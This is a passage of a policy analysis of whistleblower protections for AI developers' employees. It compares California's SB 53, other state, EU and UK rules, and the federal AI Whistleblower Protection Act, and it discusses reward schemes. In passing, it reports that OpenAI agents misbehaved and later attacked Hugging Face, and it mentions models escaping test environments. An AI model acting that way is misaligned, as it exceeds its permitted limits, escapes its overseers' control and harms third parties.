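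SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and requires companies to tell those employees about their rights. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need to be educated about those rights.

### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), written for the San Francisco Public Press, found that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September 2025. The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

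| Clause | Earlier drafts, as the San Francisco Public Press describes them | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Harm from lawful federal activity | No exemption | Exempt |
| Theft of a model | The developer must report it | The developer must report it only if it causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk |
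| Outside audits | Included | Removed |
| Maximum fine | $10 million for catastrophic incidents | $1 million per violation |

The change to the first clause removed protection for the sales engineer and the contractor. It also departed from the advice of the expert panel Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm.

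Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

As enacted, SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a foreseeable catastrophe, and their reports of legal violations need not involve harm at all. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it lists the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. It does so partly because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened, but those kinds determine which employees are covered, not what they may report.

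The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he believed the law applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports that reading. He also said the protection for reports about lawful but unsafe practices was the first he knew of, although the newspaper found that aviation, car and rail workers had had similar protection for years. He could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office would not say who was involved in them. His staff said he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance.

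Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest defence of limiting who qualifies. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that the sponsors took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Limiting coverage has some merit, because evaluators can usually judge a danger better than sales staff. But SB 53 protects only reports to managers, colleagues who can investigate and government authorities, and it exempts those reports from public records requests. Protecting the same confidential reports by contractors would not have allowed them to publish trade secrets.

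### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Its section on frontier developers took effect on 1 October. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses California's casualty and damage thresholds but leaves out a model's escape from control as a separate cause of catastrophe. It counts an intrusion as a cyberattack only if it impairs data or systems, so an intrusion in which a model only copied a database would not qualify.

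The Connecticut protection is weaker in other ways. The section bans rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation, but it does not directly ban retaliation. A company with no such policy could dismiss an evaluator and argue that it had not broken the section. The attorney general can seek an injunction, but the fine is at most $1,000 per violation. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous channel, and they must give the people who use it "reasonable updates" rather than monthly ones.

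Illinois SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's safety framework and audit duties start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's employee section and adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that may receive employees' reports. But the act gives employees no right to sue under it and omits California's rules on injunctions and the burden of proof.

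Illinois employees need these rules less, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already covers reports of dangers that break no law. Since 2025 it has protected any employee who tells a manager or a government agency, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The sales engineer would therefore have a claim in Chicago that he would not have in San Francisco.

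SB 315 also amends the general act to forbid retaliation for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. The act's main provisions list who may receive a report, but the amendment names no recipient. An employee could argue that it covers disclosures to a journalist, though a court might read it more narrowly. The new AI law also probably contains a drafting error. It exempts employee reports made under "Section 30" from public records requests, but the provisions on employee reports are in Section 20. Unless another exemption applies, those reports may be less confidential than the legislature intended.

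New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the ten section headings in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns employee protection, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing labour law. That law covers dangers to the public even when they break no law, and it protects contractors as well as employees. LawAI notes that it can cover significant harm to even one person. AI employees in New York may therefore have better protection than those in California, even without a law written specifically for them. From January 2027 they will also be able to report suspected breaches of the RAISE Act.

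### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that this protection would apply to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which could help couples who both work in AI.

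Unlike SB 53, the directive does not protect a warning about a danger that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who sees a company ignore a serious danger will often have grounds to suspect a breach. If the company in the example had assessed the model's danger properly and tightly restricted access to it, none of the three people would have had much to report under EU law.

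The directive sets different conditions for each kind of disclosure:

1. **Internal:** employees can report inside the company. The directive encourages them to start there if the company can deal with the problem and they do not fear retaliation.
2. **Official:** they can go directly to a competent authority without telling the company first. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
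3. **Public:** they can generally go to the press if they have already reported to an authority and it has not acted appropriately in time. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

The third route gives European employees a way to speak to journalists that SB 53 does not offer. It could still be too slow in a fast-moving case. If an employee had reported the OpenAI agents to an authority in late May, the normal three months would have ended in late August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. To speak to journalists before then, the employee would have had to argue that the danger was imminent.

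European employees also have an easier burden of proof. Once they show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's action.

The official place to report concerns about the most powerful models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office launched a reporting tool at the end of November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. The tool is meant only for people with a professional connection to a developer. Others can use a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's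 *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

For the tool's first eight months, people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act did not yet have the directive's protection. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged this gap and emphasised the tool's encryption. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but European law probably would not prevent her American employer from dismissing her. SB 53 would not help her much either, because foreign regulators are not among the recipients it lists for protected reports.

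### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers all industries and does not mention AI. It matters mainly to Google DeepMind's researchers in London. The act protects workers, including many contractors, who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety. It sets no minimum number of casualties, so the evaluator and the sales engineer would both have a good case if they told their employer. A tribunal can award unlimited compensation.

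Among reports made outside the company, the act most clearly protects those made to regulators on an official list, each of which covers its own subject. The country has no single AI regulator, so a researcher worried about a training run may struggle to work out which regulator to approach. Disclosures to the press must meet much stricter conditions.

### Evidence of use

California has not yet had to publish figures on how employees use SB 53, but from 1 January 2027 its attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. Illinois requires yearly reports on safety incidents from 2029, but not on reports from employees. The European Commission's description of the AI Office's tool includes no figures.

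Even California's report may contain little detail, because the attorney general must leave out anything that would reveal an employee's identity or a trade secret. If only three people have reported, this rule could exclude almost everything useful. A low number of reports would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean that companies are dealing with problems internally, or that employees do not know about the law or cannot tell whether it covers them.

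## Drafting a federal AI whistleblower law

California's SB 53 protects a safety evaluator who warns about a dangerous model, but not a sales engineer or a contractor who gives the same warning. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), would cover all three in every state. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Unlike most federal whistleblower laws for private companies, the bill would protect some warnings about dangers even when no one has broken the law.

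### What the bill provides

The main provisions of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* are as follows.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| "AI security vulnerability" | A security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or other means |
| "AI violation" | A breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security |
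| Who is covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Outside recipients | The attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress |
| Inside recipients | A supervisor, or a colleague whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem |
| Where to claim | The Labor Department first, then a federal court with a jury if there is no final decision after 180 days |
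| Remedies | The job back with seniority, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs |
| Waivers | No contract can remove these rights or make the employee go to arbitration first |

The "vulnerability" definition concerns theft. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would fit it well. An agent that breaks out of a test usually falls outside the definition, because no person acquires the model. The OpenAI staff who saw agents misbehaving in late May 2026 would have had to show that they were reporting an "AI violation".

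Even a minor breach of federal law counts as an AI violation, and the bill sets no minimum size for the company or the model. Breaches of state law do not count, so an engineer whose company ignored the safety framework California requires it to publish would need to use California's law or show that the company was also neglecting a serious danger.

### The words "failure to appropriately respond"

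Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but criticize its wording. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, they object that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

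They may overstate what an employee would have to show, since the bill asks only for a reasonable belief that the company's conduct qualifies. The timing is a bigger problem. If an engineer discovers a danger on Monday, tells her manager that afternoon and is dismissed on Tuesday, the company can argue that it had not yet failed to respond, so she never reported an AI violation. A colleague who repeated her warning a month later, after the company had done nothing, would have a better claim. Deleting the phrase would solve this.

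The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also appears in the older law that protects federal employees, and judges have had to decide what it means. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making parks and monuments less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She got her job back in 2011. As under New York's similar standard, an AI employee could defend a recorded test result much more easily than a forecast.

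### Reasonable belief or proven danger

Congress could instead protect employees only if the danger turned out to be real, which would spare companies from claims based on honest mistakes. But employees have to decide whether to speak before anyone knows whether the danger is real, often without seeing all the records. In May 2026, for example, nobody at OpenAI could have proved that its agents would attack Hugging Face in July.

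A reasonable-belief test would still exclude some disclosures, because courts usually ask whether someone with the same training and information could have believed the same thing. That standard works well enough when a specialist reports a failed test, but badly for forecasts about superintelligence, on which people with the same training disagree wildly. A drafter could reduce the difficulty by requiring the belief to concern an identifiable model, test result or missing safeguard. The law would still not protect Jacob Coxon's thread, but it would cover most of what a regulator could investigate.

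### Deadlines and money

The bill has a filing deadline that employees could easily miss. It sends complaints to the Labor Department under the rules of an aviation safety law, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which gives employees only 90 days to file. The bill sets no other deadline for this step, and employees must file with the department before they can go to court. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose the chance to sue. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally had a 90-day limit too, but Congress doubled it in 2010.

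Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year limit, but that limit applies to the later lawsuit, and its wording is unclear. The bill bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever is later. They are probably right, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if the earlier date counted. An employer's lawyer would still argue for the earlier date, and adding "whichever is later" to the bill would settle the question.

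The aviation procedure also has advantages for employees. It uses the same burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Labor Department can order the company to reinstate the employee while the case continues if it finds reasonable cause. Gitau and colleagues ask for a power to stop retaliation early, apparently without counting these reinstatement orders. The orders are not very dependable, though. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), an appeals court refused to enforce one in a Sarbanes-Oxley case.

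Double back pay may be worth much less than it sounds, because AI companies pay their staff heavily in shares and courts have not settled whether back pay includes them. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer who earns $550,000, half of it in shares, and is out of work for a year, double back pay would come to $1.1 million if the court counted the shares and $550,000 if it did not. The bill should therefore say that back pay includes equity.

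Shares the employee already owns need protection too. Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence to the bill that explicitly lists cancelling them as retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", and a court could well apply that to a threat like the one Daniel Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI. But an employee with $2 million at stake would want more certainty, and adding the sentence would have no downside for Congress.

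### Agreements that deter people from reporting

S. 1792 would make a gag clause unenforceable against someone who made a protected disclosure, but it would not ban companies from writing one. Sayidali and colleagues think this protection comes too late, because many employees will obey a clause without knowing it is void. They cite a March 2026 report in which the GAO found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them.

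Their remedy is to copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which applies whether or not an agreement has silenced anyone. This is the most useful of their proposals because it would help people who have not yet taken any risk. But someone would have to enforce it, and S. 1792 gives the Labor Department no power to fine anyone.

Gitau and colleagues would add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company that earns $40 billion a year could be fined $400 million, enough to make it review its contracts. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison for individuals if the whistleblower's report concerned a substantial danger to the public. Prison seems excessive for a dispute over why someone was dismissed, and the fines would provide most of the deterrence.

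Two of their other proposals address pressures the bill overlooks. A company can force a foreign employee to leave the country by withdrawing visa support. The first proposal would treat that as retaliation and let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continued. The second would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the company proved otherwise, as California already does. Some employees who expect to be dismissed might rush to report something first, but an employer could respond with dated records of poor performance.

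### Outside testers

The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack probably knew more about it than most OpenAI employees did. But the bill would not have protected them from OpenAI, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for work, and they took no payment. A lawyer might argue that free use of an OpenAI model was compensation, but that argument is too uncertain to rely on.

The bill's original text already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors. The people still left out are mainly unpaid testers and the staff of outside organisations. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information.

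Retaliation against an outside tester is hard to define. A company can end a tester's access because the project is over, the tester broke the security rules, or the company disliked the findings. Most of this access is still voluntary, so companies might invite fewer testers if every refusal to renew it could lead to a lawsuit. A narrower clause could forbid companies to sue testers, cancel their agreements early or lobby their employers because of a protected report, while still allowing agreements to expire normally. This would leave some retaliation unpunished, but it would be less likely to end outside testing.

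### Telling journalists

Employees would lose the bill's protection if they went to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when an earlier report has brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information.

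They call letting employees go directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees can already do so in some cases. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. Chambers had also spoken to a newspaper. Congress could draw on this precedent, although a private company's secrets raise different problems.

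Their third situation is too broad. Many AI employees believe that no US agency can stop a dangerous training run, and they may be right, so almost any of them could claim that an official report would be futile. A drafter could instead protect disclosures about an imminent danger and disclosures made after an agency has had a fixed time to act, say 30 days. Even then, the law should protect disclosure of only the information the public needs. For example, an employee can reveal that a model gave expert help with a pathogen without publishing the instructions.

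### Secrets and the receiving agency

The bill protects any "lawful act" of reporting to the listed recipients, but it has no rules for reports that contain dangerous information. An engineer could email a transcript about nerve agents to the general inbox of any member of Congress. The existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not ensure that officials store them safely.

A 1998 law lets staff at intelligence agencies take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. An AI law could set up a similar secure route for reports that contain biological, cyber or weapon-design details, and leave employees free to report everything else as they choose. The official who receives a report should not be able to keep it from Congress.

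Someone also has to investigate the danger a whistleblower reports. S. 1792 mentions "the appropriate regulatory official", but for most AI dangers no such official exists. The Labor Department would decide whether a company had retaliated, but its investigators have no reason to know whether a model can escape a test environment. The Justice Department can investigate crimes, but a dangerous training run may not be a crime. The Commerce Department has staff who test AI models, though it also promotes the industry and relies on companies to cooperate.

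The drafting guide in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) has a separate section on agencies' duties. The simplest option would be a small technical office in the Commerce Department with a secure inbox, a deadline for replying and a duty to send copies of serious reports to the relevant committees. The under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act could run it. If Congress creates no such office, its members will be the most useful recipients of reports named in the bill, because they can at least demand an explanation from the company.

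### Support, objections and the attempt to pass it

Twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Charlie Bullock of LawAI said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he saw no hidden benefit to the industry in the bill, and that the strongest criticism he could make was that it did not go far enough.

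In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee 13 months earlier. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, but it remained pending. Legal 500's account of the attempt does not name an objector or explain why the bill did not pass.

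A similar attempt that month gives some idea of what sceptical senators think. On 16 September, John Kennedy of Louisiana sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He worried that the rule would apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy thought another study would just cause delay.

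Paul's objection also has some merit against S. 1792, whose definition of AI includes almost any software that learns from data, apart from common products such as word processors. But the bill would not require anyone to redesign a product. It would restrict a hospital that uses AI only if the hospital wanted to punish someone for a report. Limiting the bill to frontier developers would address Paul's objection, but employees would then have to guess how much computing power their company had used.

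Employers probably worry most about trade secrets and misuse, as they did in California. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that the risk to trade secrets is real but argues that S. 1792 safeguards employers' legitimate interests while protecting more people than California's law does. The fear of misuse looks exaggerated, because the Labor Department rarely upholds Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, which have the same burden of proof as complaints under S. 1792 would. A company would still have to pay lawyers to answer a bad claim, and under the aviation procedure it could recover at most $1,000 if the claim were frivolous.

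The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The defence bill is probably its last chance this year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the additions lawmakers were pushing in November concerned chip exports. By the roundup's count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If every Democrat and the whistleblower bill's three Republican sponsors voted for it, it would have 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

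### The Great American AI Act and state laws

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page House discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, included employee protections as part of a much larger bargain. Sayidali and colleagues write that its whistleblower provisions, like Grassley's, use a reasonable-belief test, protect reports made inside or outside the company, and stop companies from forcing claims into arbitration. They call the draft a step forward "to an extent", which is weaker praise than they give Grassley's bill, and say it has the same gap for unpaid testers.

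For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how AI models are built, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State rules on how people use AI would have stayed in force, along with general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws, according to Saxena. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the override. They feared that technology companies would use it in court to challenge other state laws.

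The draft later became separate bills, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of that bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This could weaken employee protection even if it left SB 53's ban on retaliation in place. If state law no longer required a company to follow its published safety framework, an employee who reported that it was ignoring the framework could not cite a breach of that requirement to claim protection under California's general whistleblower law.

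S. 1792 has no clause overriding state law, so employees could choose whichever protection suited them. Trahan's revised version of 19 November would also let more protective state laws stand, though Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A drafter who wants national rules for developers to override state law could exempt state whistleblower laws in one sentence.

Senators held their own bipartisan talks on AI safety in September. The talks had stalled by the 29th, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

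### Whether to pay whistleblowers

A ban on retaliation is meant to leave whistleblowers no worse off, while rewards would leave some of them better off. Congress can enact either without the other, and S. 1792 offers no rewards.

The best-known federal whistleblower reward programme is the SEC's. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people. The year before, it awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, so most tips earn nothing.

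A much older law, the False Claims Act, rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* says whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers. The figure also does not show how many whistleblowers would have come forward without a possible reward.

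Several studies have tried to find out what the money changes:

- Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, and 14% elsewhere.
- Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies for which the SEC's rewards were a new threat with companies already exposed to similar state laws. They estimated that the programme made fraud 12% to 22% less likely in the first group.
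- Jetson Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, tracked Medicare spending after successful whistleblower lawsuits. He estimated that lawsuits with $1.9 billion in settlements deterred about $19 billion of improper spending over five years.

The first comparison probably overstates the effect of rewards, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways. The second study has a better comparison group, but its data exclude undetected fraud. The third covers only successful cases. All three still find an effect in the same direction, and it would be surprising if large payments had no effect.

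Experiments give less support to small payments. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel surveyed about 2,000 people on how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. Rewards mattered most when people did not find the misconduct very offensive, and could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when they did. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's laboratory study, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), found that rewards increased reporting without substantially weakening people's other motives.

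None of these studies is about AI safety. Someone who thinks a model could kill millions of people already has a strong motive to report it, but may worry about losing their shares. Protecting those shares would probably encourage them more than a distant chance of an award. Rewards could matter more for routine violations that an employee might otherwise ignore, such as a false statement in an audit.

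Employers fear that rewards draw people away from internal channels. When the SEC was designing its programme, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted employees to report to their companies first. The SEC refused to require this, but if employees who report internally also report to the agency within 120 days, it treats them as having reported on the earlier date. An AI programme would need a much shorter period, since a dangerous test might be over in a week. It should also reduce awards for people who delay, because an award set as a share of the penalty is worth more after the damage has grown.

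### New York City's proposal to share penalties

One of the ten AI bills that the New York City Council considered in October 2026 would give whistleblowers a share of penalties. The city already does this for air pollution. People who film lorries idling illegally can claim 25% of the fine, or $87.50 of a $350 fine, and they now submit tens of thousands of complaints a year. The scheme works because a video proves the offence and the fine is certain. A complaint about an AI company's safety tests would be much harder to prove.

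The reward also depends on the council's other bills, because a city can fine a company only for breaking a rule. The fines have to be large as well. New York's 2021 law on hiring algorithms caps fines at $1,500 per violation. A quarter of that is $375, which would not persuade an engineer earning $557,000 a year to risk her job. The council would need far higher penalties, or a way to count many violations at once.

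State and federal penalties vary just as much. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million. A whistleblower would get none of it under the SEC's formula, which pays only when the penalty exceeds $1 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $365 million a year, so a 10% share could reach $36.5 million.

But a researcher who warns about a lawful training run would get nothing under any of these schemes, because the company has broken no rule and there is no penalty to share. Congress could instead create fixed awards, funded by a levy on frontier developers, for reports that lead an agency to confirm a serious danger. The agency would have to pay only for confirmed facts, such as a hidden test result, because paying for forecasts would reward the most frightening ones.
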